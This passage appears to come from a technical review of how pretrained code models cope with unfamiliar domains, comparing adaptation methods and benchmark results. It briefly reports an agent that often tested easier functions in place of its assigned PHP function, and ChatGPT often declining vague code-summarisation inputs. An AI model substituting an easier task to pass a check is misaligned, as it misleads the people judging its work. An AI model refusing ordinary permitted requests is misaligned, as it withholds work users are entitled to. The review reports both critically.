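| Classification, tokens (CodeBERT, Java250) | 82.6 / 93.0 | 85.9 / 92.6 | 84.6 / 92.7 | 84.3 / 92.9 |
| Retrieval, tokens (CodeT5, Python) | 34.0 / 64.4 | 71.6 / 81.3 | 71.6 / 81.3 | 71.5 / 81.2 |
| Repair, syntax (CodeT5, short functions) | 11.0 / 21.9 | 22.8 / 24.8 | 22.9 / 27.9 | 23.3 / 27.5 |
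| Translation (CodeT5, trained on Java to C#) | 0.0 / 64.3 | 41.0 / 0.0 | 41.0 / 0.0 | 34.5 / 35.2 |

Adapting the models on labelled programs hardly improved their classification of programs with unusual syntax. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to at most 82.4%, a difference small enough to be chance, since the adapted models were tested on only 3,000 programs. Lack of training data is not an obvious explanation, because adaptation used 12,000 labelled programs. The unusual programs may be harder to classify, or each may be unusual in its own way, so that learning from one doesn't help with the next. Learning from one program should help more with others when the shift is to a new application domain, because programs in a domain share more. NumPy projects, for example, have much in common.

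In retrieval, by contrast, adaptation raised MRR on shifted code by 37 to 40 points for all five models. All except RoBERTa then scored higher on shifted code than they had on ordinary code before adaptation. Scores on the original test data also rose, which Shi and colleagues interpret as positive transfer between the two distributions.

There is a simpler explanation for that second increase. The shifted examples in retrieval and repair are rewritten copies of the original test examples, and Shi and colleagues seem to have used four fifths of these copies for adaptation. If so, the models trained on altered versions of most of the original test set. In classification, where the shifted programs are not copies, scores on the original test set barely changed. The gain on shifted code is more credible because the shifted test examples were held out, although some may come from the same repositories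 as the examples used for adaptation.

Forgetting was most severe in translation. After fine-tuning, CodeT5 translated 41% of the shifted examples exactly but none of the original ones, and EWC made no difference. Replay preserved about half of the original score but lowered the score on the new data by 6.5 points. Someone who needs a model only for the target domain could accept the forgetting, or keep the old model for everything else.

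Shi and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal representations of ordinary and shifted code are, but they did not test adaptation without labels. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, averaged 0.940 in settings where every score fell and 0.982 in the others. There might therefore be a mismatch for feature alignment to correct. But retrieval, with a similarity of 0.876, lowers the first average considerably, and the comparison doesn't show that aligning the representations would restore the scores.

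Shi and colleagues used these measurements to choose which labelled examples to adapt on. RoBERTa's MRR on shifted Python code was 66.2% with this method, compared with 57.4% with ordinary replay. Their procedure assigns more of the difficult examples to training and more of the easy ones to validation, then reports the validation score, so some of the gain may come from an easier test. It also uses the validation data repeatedly to select the best configuration, and they acknowledge that the reported gains may be optimistic.

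## Fine-tuning, retrieved examples and merged models in pretrained code models

Type4Py's network learns about code only from its training projects. Developers first train a pretrained code model to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a huge body of public code, which requires no labels, before adapting it to a task. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen, 2026) adapts two such models, StarCoder and DeepSeekCoder. StarCoder's pretraining data contain about one trillion tokens and DeepSeekCoder's about two trillion, mostly from GitHub and in more than 80 programming languages. Collections of this size almost certainly include a lot of Flask and NumPy code, so a model whose labelled examples all come from one of these domains has still seen the other during pretraining.

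Pretraining can replace target labels more fully for some tasks than for others. Public code contains many comments and type annotations, so the pretraining data already includes many correct answers for code summarisation and type inference. It includes few functions marked as vulnerable, so a vulnerability detector still needs labels. Private code and code written after pretraining can also differ from the pretraining data.

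Pretraining also makes losses harder to measure. Arakelyan and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI's Codex had been trained on the functions they used to test it. If it had, their results would understate the loss on private code.

### Losses on new organisations, projects and modules

Arakelyan and colleagues tested Codex, CodeT5 (700 million parameters) and the GPT-3.5 Turbo version of ChatGPT, all of which are now old. The two tasks were summarising a JavaScript function and writing a function from its description. The test data came from 8 organisations, 15 projects and 10 modules that were absent from the training data.

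Each model received a few examples from either the target domain or a random other domain. Both versions get the same amount of practice at the task, so the difference between them shows how much it helps to have examples from the right domain. CodeT5 was fine-tuned on the examples, while Codex and ChatGPT received them in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. The table gives the range of scores across the three kinds of domain. Summaries have BLEU scores, and generated code has CodeBLEU scores, which also compare syntax and the flow of data:

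| Model and number of examples | Task | Examples from another domain | Examples from the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, 8 | Summaries | 3.6–4.5 | 12.7–14.4 |
| CodeT5, 32 | Summaries | 5.0–6.3 | 16.8–18.3 |
| CodeT5, 32 | Code | 14.4–15.2 | 16.1–18.6 |
| Codex, 8 | Summaries | 6.7–7.2 | 19.0–20.7 |
| Codex, 8 | Code | 16.8–17.5 | 23.9–25.7 |
| ChatGPT, 8 | Summaries | 5.5–6.6 | 7.5–9.2 |

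Examples from the target domain roughly tripled the scores of CodeT5 and Codex for summarizing code. Some of this gain probably comes from matching style. Developers on one project tend to phrase their comments alike, and BLEU measures word overlap, so a model can score higher by copying their phrasing without understanding the code any better.

CodeT5 gained much less on code generation. Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that the task was so hard for CodeT5 that the domain made little difference. ChatGPT's scores are hard to interpret because it often declined to answer vague inputs, and each refusal counted as zero.

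### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a *d* × *d* matrix, B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *d*. For *d* = 1,024 and *r* = 4, the correction has 2 × 1,024 × 4 = 8,192 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 1,048,576 numbers in W.

CodeT5 scored 20.9 to 21.2 BLEU on code summarization when fine-tuned with LoRA on 32 labeled target examples, compared with 16.8 to 18.3 with full fine-tuning. The two methods did about equally well on code generation. Training fewer parameters may help when labels are scarce, but Arakelyan and colleagues also trained the LoRA versions for 1,000 steps and the fully fine-tuned ones for only 500.

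### Retrieved examples in place of target labels

Arakelyan and colleagues also adapted CodeT5 without target labels. For each of the 32 test functions in a domain, they searched the labelled training data for the 4, 8 or 32 most similar examples, comparing the vectors that CodeT5 computes for them. They then fine-tuned the model on all the retrieved examples. This resembles importance weighting with a weight of zero for every example not retrieved.

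A multitask version of CodeT5, trained on all the source domains together, scored lower without further adaptation than it did after training on a few labeled examples from the target domain. The same was true of a model prepared by meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly from few examples.

Retrieval helped considerably. These are BLEU scores for summaries:

| Starting model | Examples for fine-tuning | New organisations | New projects | New modules |
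|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | 4 similar source examples per test function | 23.5 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| Multitask | 128 source examples chosen by fast vote-k | 11.0 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Plain CodeT5 | 8 target labels | 13.1 | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| Plain CodeT5 | 32 target labels | 17.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 |

Fast vote-k is a method for selecting varied, representative examples. The first two rows have the same starting model and at most 128 examples each, so the difference between them comes from the choice of examples.

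The last two rows use a weaker starting model, which exaggerates the advantage of retrieval over target labels. When both methods start from the multitask model, retrieval does about as well on summaries as direct fine-tuning on 8 to 16 target labels, or somewhat better, so fine-tuning overtakes it at roughly that point. On code generation, retrieval sometimes beat fine-tuning on even 32 target labels, the largest number tested. Retrieving more examples doesn't keep retrieval ahead for longer, since summary scores fell to between 18.1 and 19.7 with 32 examples per test function, whereas more target labels kept improving the model.

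The comparison is cleaner for Codex because the model is the same throughout. Codex scored about 22 on summaries for new organisations when its prompt included eight examples retrieved separately for each function, and 19.0 to 20.7 with eight examples from the target domain. An example's resemblance to the function seems to matter more than whether it comes from the same project. Codex's score fell by 6 to 9 points when the examples were picked at random from everything retrieved for the domain.

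Some retrieved functions were near copies of test functions, so the model could produce the reference answer almost exactly. Retrieval would probably help less on a private project that shares little code with public ones.

### Program repair with and without the target project

Zirak and Hemmati (2022), in *Improving Automated Program Repair with Domain Adaptation*, measured how much performance a repair model loses on projects missing from its training data. They studied TFix, a version of the language model T5 fine-tuned on about 100,000 one-line JavaScript fixes. TFix takes the faulty line, the lines next to it and an error message from the code checker ESLint, and writes a corrected line.

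Zirak and Hemmati trained TFix models with and without fixes from eight chosen projects, then tested them on 406 other bugs from those projects. The eight projects make up less than 2% of the data, so leaving them out hardly changed the amount of training. The large model matched the developer's fix for 66.0% of bugs when its training included the projects and 54.2% when it did not. The small model dropped only from 56.4% to 54.9%, so the large model had no advantage on unfamiliar projects. The researchers think the large model has enough parameters to learn the habits of individual projects, while the small one learns only general repairs.

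They then adapted the large model to each project separately, using between 98 and 345 training examples per project:

| Method | Exact fixes | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.2% | None |
| Retraining with all eight projects included | 66.0% | 43 hours |
| Full fine-tuning | 67.2% | 7 minutes |
| Adapter layers | 67.5% | 5 minutes |
| Curriculum, most typical examples first | 64.3% | 1.5 minutes |
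| Curriculum, most confident predictions first | 59.6% | 47 seconds |
| Curriculum, shortest lines first | 57.1% | 1 minute |

Adapter layers are small new layers inserted between a model's existing layers. As with LoRA, fine-tuning changes only the added parameters and leaves the existing ones fixed. A curriculum is full fine-tuning that starts with the examples judged easiest and adds harder ones later.

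Full fine-tuning and adapter layers differ by one bug out of 406, so the choice between them depends on practical matters such as storage. Adapter layers take up about 20 MB per project, and a full copy of the model takes up 2.8 GB. Neither method made the large model worse on other projects, unlike some of the adaptation that Shi and colleagues tested.

### Artificial bugs as synthetic target labels

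Many projects have no usable record of past fixes, but every project has plenty of code that works. Zirak and Hemmati used this code to create synthetic labels in three steps:

1. They reversed the source data, so that a second model, TBug, learned to turn a correct line into a faulty one. TBug also received the type of error to introduce.
2. They applied TBug to correct lines from the target project.
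3. They fine-tuned TFix on the resulting pairs, with the artificial bug as the input and the original line as the answer.

This raised the large model's share of exact fixes from 54.2% to 59.9%, or 23 more bugs, 16 of which came from two of the eight projects. Fine-tuning on real bugs fixed 53 more.

This method turns the unlabelled target code into labelled examples and then trains as usual. Unlike feature alignment, it does not force the two domains to look alike. The project's own code supplies P(*y*), the distribution of correct lines, and TBug supplies P(*x*|*y*), the ways a correct line can go wrong. The method assumes that developers on different projects make similar mistakes in similar lines, which amounts to assuming a prior-probability shift.

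This approach suits repair because the right answer is itself code, whereas in type inference it is a type, which unannotated projects lack. One could try the approach in vulnerability detection by inserting flaws into safe functions.

The experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. The faulty versions were artificial, but the "correct" lines were developers' fixes of known bugs, and TBug was given the type of each original error. A user would have to guess which lines are likely to contain bugs and of what kind.

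In a second repair system, a CodeBERT-based one for Java, leaving the target projects out of training lowered accuracy by 26.1 points for short functions and 5.3 for longer ones. Training on artificial bugs recovered about 23 and 4 of those points, as much as training on real bugs did, though the tests included only about 200 bugs.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning on private code

Private code is a better test of unfamiliar domains because public pretraining data are unlikely to include it. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used C++ server code from WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, to test six models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, four from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and two from DeepSeek-Coder. In each of 50,000 test cases, the models had to predict a line of code from the 20 lines before it. A further 120,000 files served both as training data for fine-tuning and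 as the collection searched for retrieval.

No one had to label anything, because the next line of code is the correct answer. For retrieval, the program placed five functions or classes from the collection in front of the 20 lines. These are the shares of lines predicted exactly, averaged over the six models:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.8% |
| Five random pieces of code | 24.2% |
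| Retrieval with CodeBERT vectors | 24.2% |
| Retrieval with UniXcoder vectors | 41.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.2% |
| Retrieval with CoCoSoDa vectors | 49.2% |
| Retrieval with BM25 | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning and BM25 together | 57.4% |

BM25 is a decades-old search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. It did better than all the neural methods, perhaps because the names of internal functions and classes help identify relevant examples in company code. With BM25, even the smallest model (52.5%) beat the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter one (50.5%). Retrieval with CodeBERT's vectors did no better than choosing examples at random, so the benefit of retrieval depends heavily on the search method.

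BM25 retrieval added 13.2 points when combined with fine-tuned models, compared with 3.7 for fine-tuning models that already used BM25. Retrieval also kept improving with more code for longer than fine-tuning did. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the collection from 90,000 to 120,000 files, BM25 gained another 2.3 points on three of the smaller models, while fine-tuning gained only 0.35.

Fine-tuning took between 3.5 and 41 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, but the adapted model then ran at its normal speed. Retrieval took two minutes to build the BM25 index and about 11 milliseconds per search, but the retrieved code made the input ten times as long and cut the models' throughput by 78%. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at writing general Python programs, another case of forgetting.

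The test files come from the same code base as the training and retrieval files. This setup resembles the work of a developer extending existing WeChat code, but a team starting an unrelated product would probably gain less. Although Wang and colleagues removed duplicate files, near copies of individual functions may remain, and a word-based search would be good at finding them.

### Low-rank adaptation to a named library

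Freire and colleagues compared LoRA with examples in the prompt for two Python libraries, scikit-learn for machine learning and OpenCV for image processing. They had GPT-4o write about 20,000 exercises with solutions for each library, so the labels were again synthetic. The adapted models then solved separate tasks, and a solution counted only if it passed its tests:

| Method | StarCoder-1B, scikit-learn | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, scikit-learn | StarCoder-1B, OpenCV | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, OpenCV |
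|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.2% | 32.9% | 0% | 20% |
| Three fixed examples in the prompt | 3.9% | 28.9% | 10% | 0% |
| Three retrieved examples in the prompt | 4.6% | 29.6% | 0% | 20% |
| LoRA | 20.4% | 33.9% | 20% | 50% |

LoRA scored best in every column, but only StarCoder's improvement on scikit-learn is reasonably well supported, with 31 of 152 tasks solved instead of 20. DeepSeekCoder's gain on scikit-learn was one or two tasks. OpenCV had only ten tasks, so LoRA's gains of 20 and 30 points there correspond to two and three tasks.

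Retrieval lowered the scores on scikit-learn, although it was the best single method on WeChat's code. With retrieved examples, StarCoder's programs looked more like the reference solutions to the exercises but passed the tests less often. Retrieval may have helped more on WeChat's code because a similar function from the same code base can contain almost the exact line a model has to predict, while the solution to another exercise shows how to use a library but solves a different problem. Long prompts may also easily distract small models.

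Both studies use small models that are well behind the best current ones. A stronger model may need less help with a public library such as scikit-learn, but it still has no information about a company's internal functions unless someone provides it.

### Merging the weights of specialist models

An organisation may already have several fine-tuned models, each good in one domain. Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging*, tried to combine such models into one without further training. The task was clone detection, or deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Of the two benchmarks, BigCloneBench pairs Java functions with each other, and CLCDSA pairs Java solutions to contest problems with Python ones. The shift is therefore in programming language and data source rather than application domain.

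Two copies of UniXcoder, each fine-tuned on one benchmark, did well at home and very badly away. F1 scores are in percent:

| Training data | BigCloneBench | CLCDSA |
|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | 94.0 | 26.9 |
| CLCDSA | 25.9 | 92.4 |

The two detectors failed in different ways. The detector trained on Java pairs recognised only 18% of the clones in CLCDSA. The detector trained on CLCDSA found 79% of the clones in BigCloneBench, but only 16% of the pairs it flagged were clones. About 14% of all pairs in BigCloneBench are clones, so flagging every pair would have given nearly the same F1.

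Merging works on the changes that fine-tuning made. If θ_base stands for the parameters of the original UniXcoder and θ₁ and θ₂ for those of the two specialists, the changes are δ₁ = θ₁ − θ_base and δ₂ = θ₂ − θ_base. The simplest merged model adds half of each to the original:

θ_merged = θ_base + ½δ₁ + ½δ₂.

One way to merge two specialist models is to average their parameters. A second method, TIES, first sets the specialists' smallest changes to zero and then resolves conflicts where they changed a parameter in opposite directions. If one specialist raised a parameter by 0.04 and the other lowered it by 0.01, averaging raises it by 0.015. TIES keeps only the larger change and raises the parameter by half of 0.04, or 0.02. A third method, WUDI, searches for the combined change to each layer that interferes least with what either specialist learned.

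| Model | BigCloneBench | CLCDSA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector (GraphCodeBERT) | 89.1 | 49.5 | 69.3 |
| Simple average | 89.3 | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| TIES | 89.0 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| WUDI | 93.5 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| One model trained on both datasets | 93.3 | 92.2 | 92.7 |

Merging recovered most of the loss, though joint training still performed better. Merging takes less than five minutes on an ordinary processor and requires no data, so two companies could combine their detectors without showing each other their code.

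The specialists must start from the same pretrained model. WUDI's average fell to 65.6% when one came from UniXcoder and the other from CodeBERT. Adding the changes from two different networks makes little sense because the same position in each need not have the same function. When two specialists had a common origin, 59.5% of the changes had the same sign, compared with 50.4%, about what chance would produce, when their origins differed.

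Merging can only combine domains that already have a trained specialist model. Roy and colleagues also report that merged models generalise better to an unseen kind of data, clones written by a language model, with F1 scores of up to 60.9% against 15.1% for joint training. But half of the pairs in that test are clones, so a detector that labels every pair a clone would score 66.7%. The UniXcoder detectors had a precision between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing, and the merged model had a higher F1 than the jointly trained one because it labelled more pairs as clones.

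### Requirements and gains

The gains below are in points of each study's own score, so they are comparable only within a study:

| Remedy | Needed from the target domain | Other requirements | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot fine-tuning (Arakelyan and colleagues) | 32 labelled functions | None | 11.0 to 13.3 BLEU over 32 labels from another domain |
| LoRA (Arakelyan and colleagues) | 32 labelled functions | None | 14.6 to 16.0 BLEU over 32 labels from another domain |
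| Fine-tuning on retrieved examples (Arakelyan and colleagues) | Unlabelled functions | Labelled source data to search | About as much as 8 to 16 target labels on summaries |
| Full fine-tuning for repair (Zirak and Hemmati) | 98 to 345 bug fixes per project | None | 13.1 |
| Adapter layers for repair (Zirak and Hemmati) | 98 to 345 bug fixes per project | None | 13.3 |
| Artificial bugs (Zirak and Hemmati) | Correct lines and likely error types | Source bug fixes to train the generator | 5.7 |
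| Full fine-tuning for completion (Wang and colleagues) | 120,000 unlabelled files | Hours of training | 19.4 |
| BM25 retrieval for completion (Wang and colleagues) | 120,000 unlabelled files | Longer prompts, slower answers | 29.0 |
| LoRA on synthetic exercises (Freire and colleagues) | None | A stronger model to write about 20,000 exercises | 7.2 and 1.0 on scikit-learn |
| Merging with TIES (Roy and colleagues) | A specialist trained on target labels | A second specialist with the same starting model | 17.2 over the best single detector |

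## Records from real projects and scores of current language models by domain

Gruner and colleagues knew exactly which code Type4Py had trained on, but a company that buys a finished model doesn't know what it was trained on. Most evidence about models in everyday use comes from project records, editor logs and tests of models with secret training data. This evidence can show that a model does worse on one kind of software than on another, but not that distribution shift is the cause, because task difficulty and data quality usually differ too.

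### Defect prediction between projects

A new project has no bug history, so a team that wants to predict its defects has to use a model trained on another project. In *Cross-project defect prediction*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) tested this approach on 622 combinations of training and test data from 12 systems. They counted a prediction as successful if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 75%. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) met that standard.

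The systems include Firefox, the programming tool Eclipse and eight Microsoft products. The predictor received a few numbers about each file or component, such as the share of lines added or deleted, the complexity of the code and the number of bugs found before release.

In a lecture also titled *Cross-project defect prediction*, Zimmermann compares two web browsers. A predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective components in Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer found 4% of those in Firefox, with a precision of 54%. Sharing an application domain therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor will transfer. A symmetric measure such as the Wasserstein distance can't explain the difference, since it gives the same value in both directions.

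Across all the combinations, accuracy was higher when both projects came from the same domain, but precision and recall showed no significant difference. This is weaker support for a domain effect than it may seem. If π is the share of defective components, the error rate is

1 − accuracy = π × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The first term in the brackets counts missed defects and the second counts false alarms. If precision and recall are both 60%, the two terms add up to 0.8, so accuracy is 76% when 30% of components are defective and 92% when 10% are. The test projects in same-domain pairs may simply have had fewer defects.

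Zimmermann and colleagues also built decision trees to help choose a training project. The highest recall for any group of project pairs was 73%, and the highest accuracy was 84%. The characteristics that defined these best groups included the number of pre-release bugs, the intended audience and the operating system, but not the application domain.

The 3.4% figure doesn't measure how much performance a predictor loses in a new project, because many predictors fail the same standard in the project they were trained on. Zimmermann lists six predictors from an earlier study that made predictions within a single project, and only two had both precision and recall above 75%. A fairer measure would compare each predictor trained on another project with one trained on the test project's own history.

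The published results are compatible with three kinds of shift. Firefox's code may simply change more often than Internet Explorer's (covariate shift), or the browsers may differ only in their share of defective components (prior-probability shift). Turhan's 2012 overview covers both of these. There may also be concept shift, since the two organisations may record pre-release bugs differently.

### Completion requests in code editors

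Editor logs record what developers ask a model to do. Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues (2019), in *When Code Completion Fails*, tested models on 15,245 completions that 66 developers had used while writing C# in Visual Studio. For comparison, they removed random tokens from the same files, as most completion benchmarks do, and tested how well the same models restored them.

The best model was an n-gram model, which counts how often each token follows the five before it. It also had a memory of the current file, other recently edited files and earlier completions. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on names was 67.4% for the artificial gaps and 43.5% for real requests. Without the memory, it scored 15.8% and 14.9%.

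A change of application domain can't explain the 24-point gap, because both tests used the same files and training data. The gap comes from which names the model had to predict. A randomly placed blank probably often falls on a name that appears elsewhere in the file and so is in the model's memory, whereas developers may ask for help more often with names they haven't used recently.

The results also depend on where the requested name comes from. These are the MRRs for real requests, in percent:

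| Origin of the name | n-gram model with memory | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Same project | 40.5 | 8.3 |
| Third-party library | 41 | 27 |
| C# core library | 53 | 44 |

The neural network could not learn new names, and nearly half of the requested names were missing from its training data. Type4Py had the same problem with unseen types. Newer language models assemble names from shorter pieces, so they can produce names that were not in their training data, but they still need some source of information that those names exist.

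The slowest 10% of completions accounted for more than half of the time developers spent on completions. The best model's MRR was only about 19% on requests that took over three seconds, and an average over all requests does not show how poorly it did on these difficult ones.

Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models for Code Completion*, later collected over 600,000 valid completions from more than 1,200 users of an editor extension. The extension suggested lines of code from three language models, all now old, and users accepted 4.91% of the suggestions on average. This rate understates the models' accuracy because the extension competed with any other completion tools developers had installed, and developers sometimes ignored a suggestion and then typed identical code.

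Izadi and colleagues also examined 1,690 requests by hand. They attributed 66.3% of failures to the models' own limitations, such as choosing the wrong variable, and 24.4% to a mismatch between how the models were trained and how developers used them. For example, developers often requested a completion halfway through a word, where the text is split into unusual tokens. Just over half of the requests already had code to the right of the cursor, which two of the three models could not use. These mismatches can occur in any application domain.

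### Scores by domain in 2026

Recent benchmarks of language models report differences between domains but usually don't show what causes them. In *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026), 14 models wrote unit tests, short programs that check whether a function works. The 3,642 functions came from real projects in six domains, including web frameworks, scientific computing, and data structures and algorithms.

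The models consistently did best on data structures and algorithms. Scores in more specialised domains were lower and more variable, and some combinations of domain and programming language were hard for every model. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that models are more familiar with algorithms because these are common in existing benchmarks. Algorithms may also be easier to test, since a sorting function needs only a list as input, while a function from a web framework may need a complete request and a configured application. With only 6 to 10 projects per language, one awkward project can strongly affect a domain's score.

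A domain's score depends on how hard its tasks are, which libraries they require and how much similar code the model was trained on. Gruner and colleagues retrained Type4Py to isolate the effect of its training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-5.2.

Comparing two models on the same tasks removes part of the ambiguity, because both face the same difficulty. These are the shares of functions, in percent, for which all of a model's tests passed:

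| Model | Rust | Julia | Go | Ruby | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8 | 19.9 | 23.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 |

GPT-5.2 is 19 points ahead in Ruby and 17 points behind in PHP. This 36-point swing must come from something specific to the models, because if one language's tasks were harder by the same amount for both models, the difference between their scores would be the same in both languages. The cause could be their training data or how each model sets up its tests.

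*DevBench* (2026) reports a similar case with newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54.1% of the Python tasks but only 9.9% of the C# tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least 36.1% in each of six languages, so the C# tasks weren't impossibly hard. A lack of training code is also an unlikely explanation for Claude's low C# score, because C# is a common language.

In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared 18 application domains, each represented by one specialised language. They tested seven models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7, but none of the leading closed models. On average, 31.4% of the models' programs had valid syntax and 11.6% did what the task required. The share of correct programs was 47.1% for GDScript, used in games, 42.4% for Verilog, used in hardware design, and zero for the languages chosen for bioinformatics, scientific computing and quantum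 computing.

Zhou and colleagues then divided the variation in these scores into parts, using the model

score of model *m* in domain *d* = overall average + effect of *d* + effect of *m* + remainder.

The domain accounted for 77% of the variation in scores and the model for 8%, leaving a remainder of 15%. Each domain also has its own language, tasks and checker, so the 77% is not an estimate of distribution shift. Shift could also contribute to the remainder. For example, if every model's training data contained little OpenQASM 3, the quantum-computing language, the resulting loss would be part of the domain effect, but if this were true of only one model, much of the loss would go into the remainder. The model's share also depends on which models were tested, and their scores could not differ in the three domains where all seven scored zero.

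Some of the errors do appear to come from training data. SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, has a different syntax from its predecessor, and models often wrote fragments in the older syntax. Zhou and colleagues found a similar mixture of old and new syntax in OpenQASM 3. In such cases, a model may have seen plenty of related code, but for an older version with different syntax.

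### Domain benchmarks from 2024

Two benchmarks from 2024 reported some of the larger gaps between domains. For *DOMAINEVAL*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2024) took 2,454 functions from public Python projects, replaced each with a description and had 12 language models write the code. A solution counted only if it passed the project's tests. The average pass rate was 82.4% for computation, 37.5% for system tasks and 33.1% for cryptography. Llama-2-13B-chat had the largest gap, 68.9 points, with 80.9% on computation and 12.0% on cryptography.

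All 12 models had similar strengths and weaknesses, as one would expect if the cryptography tasks were harder. An earlier study with BigCodeBench had found that models were good at cryptography. Zhu and colleagues explain that BigCodeBench's tasks required models to call existing cryptographic libraries, whereas theirs required models to write the cryptographic code themselves. How hard a domain appears can therefore depend on the task.

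In *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced DomainCodeBench, which has 200 tasks from each of 12 application domains. They scored ten models with CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the original code. On HumanEval, a general benchmark of short Python functions, GPT-4 had solved 83.5% of the problems and DeepSeekCoder-33B had solved 50.6%. On DomainCodeBench, however, DeepSeekCoder-33B scored higher than GPT-4 in 10 of the 12 domains.

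Zheng and colleagues conclude that strong general performance doesn't guarantee strong performance in a particular domain. But HumanEval checks whether code works, while CodeBLEU penalises correct solutions that differ from the original, and GPT-4 may have written such solutions. The original code was also public before 2023, so the models may have trained on it.

Comparing only the CodeBLEU scores of models with equal HumanEval scores is more informative. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B and StarCoder2-15B both solved 45.1% of HumanEval, but DeepSeekCoder-6.7B scored 7.4 CodeBLEU points higher on blockchain code and 1.9 points lower on games. So models can have strengths in different domains even under the same measure, though this comparison doesn't show whether training data are responsible.

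The amount of public code doesn't explain the scores well either. The ten models' average CodeBLEU was 45.2 for blockchain, 35.9 for data analysis and 33.9 for web development, although web code is extremely common. Scores also varied within domains. Nine of the models averaged 39.8 for supply-chain software and 31.6 for human-resources software, both of which count as enterprise applications.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

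If a model fails because it lacks information about a domain, supplying that information should help. Zhou and colleagues tested this on five of their specialised languages, including SysML v2 and UFL, the language for scientific computing. They gave the models documentation or example code, feedback from the checker, or both:

| Help for the model | Increase in correct programs, in points |
|---|---|
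| Checker feedback to repair a first attempt | 3.8 |
| Checker feedback and documentation to repair a first attempt | 7.4 |
| Documentation before the first attempt | 8.0 |
| Documentation before the first attempt, then both for repair | 16.3 |

The last method gained more than the sum of the separate gains from documentation and feedback. Documentation can supply the right functions and syntax, and feedback can then reveal mistakes in how the model used them. However, the feedback came from the same tools used for evaluation, so a user would need a comparable checker to get the same benefit.

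Documentation helped less with program structure. In the robot-control language, retrieved examples helped models write valid files, but the robot's actions could still be in the wrong order.

In DomainCodeBench, Zheng and colleagues distinguished between knowledge of a domain's libraries and knowledge of the user's project. They gave nine models up to three kinds of information: the library functions that the original solution used, the project's own code on which it depended, and similar code from elsewhere in the project. These are the gains in CodeBLEU for DeepSeekCoder-33B, with the average taken over all 12 domains:

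| Information supplied | Data analysis | Web development | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library functions | 1.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Project dependencies | 4.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Library functions and dependencies | 5.3 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| Similar code | 6.8 | 10.9 | 12.0 |
| Similar code and library functions | 7.0 | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| Similar code and dependencies | 10.2 | 17.5 | 17.6 |

Information about libraries helped the least, even though it came from the correct solution. Zheng and colleagues found that models often couldn't use a library function correctly even when told which one they needed. Similar code shows how to use the function. Retrieval was also the best single method on WeChat's private code, perhaps for the same reason.

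When given similar code and dependencies, DeepSeekCoder-33B improved from 38.9 to 56.4 on web development and from 39.7 to 49.8 on data analysis. Its web development score went from slightly below its data analysis score to well above it, so the model probably scored low on web development at first more because it lacked information about the projects than because it was unfamiliar with web programming. Some of the improvement may only reflect a closer match in style.

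Le Quang and colleagues measured whether tests passed, which avoids this problem. When they added the rest of the file to the prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose in all five languages. GPT-5.2's rose in four but fell in Ruby from 25.8% to 13.0%, while Claude's rose there from 6.4% to 16.3%. GPT-5.2 lost its large lead in Ruby, which suggests that the lead had little to do with better knowledge of the language.

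They also tested an agent, Claude Code, that could explore the whole project, run its tests and correct them. On a smaller set of functions, they compared it with the same model making a single attempt. The table gives the share of functions for which all tests passed and the share for which the tests called the intended function, both in percent:

| Language | Passed, single attempt | Passed, agent | Called the function, single attempt | Called the function, agent |
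|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 42.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Rust | 38.5 | 72.3 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Ruby | 30.0 | 78.6 | 84.3 | 68.6 |
| PHP | 48.3 | 59.8 | 98.9 | 27.6 |
| Julia | 45.5 | 72.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 |

The same model passed far more often with access to the project, so its low scores on single attempts don't necessarily mean it lacked domain knowledge. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reading the project from the benefit of running and correcting the tests. The PHP result is misleading because the agent often tested easier functions instead of its assigned one.
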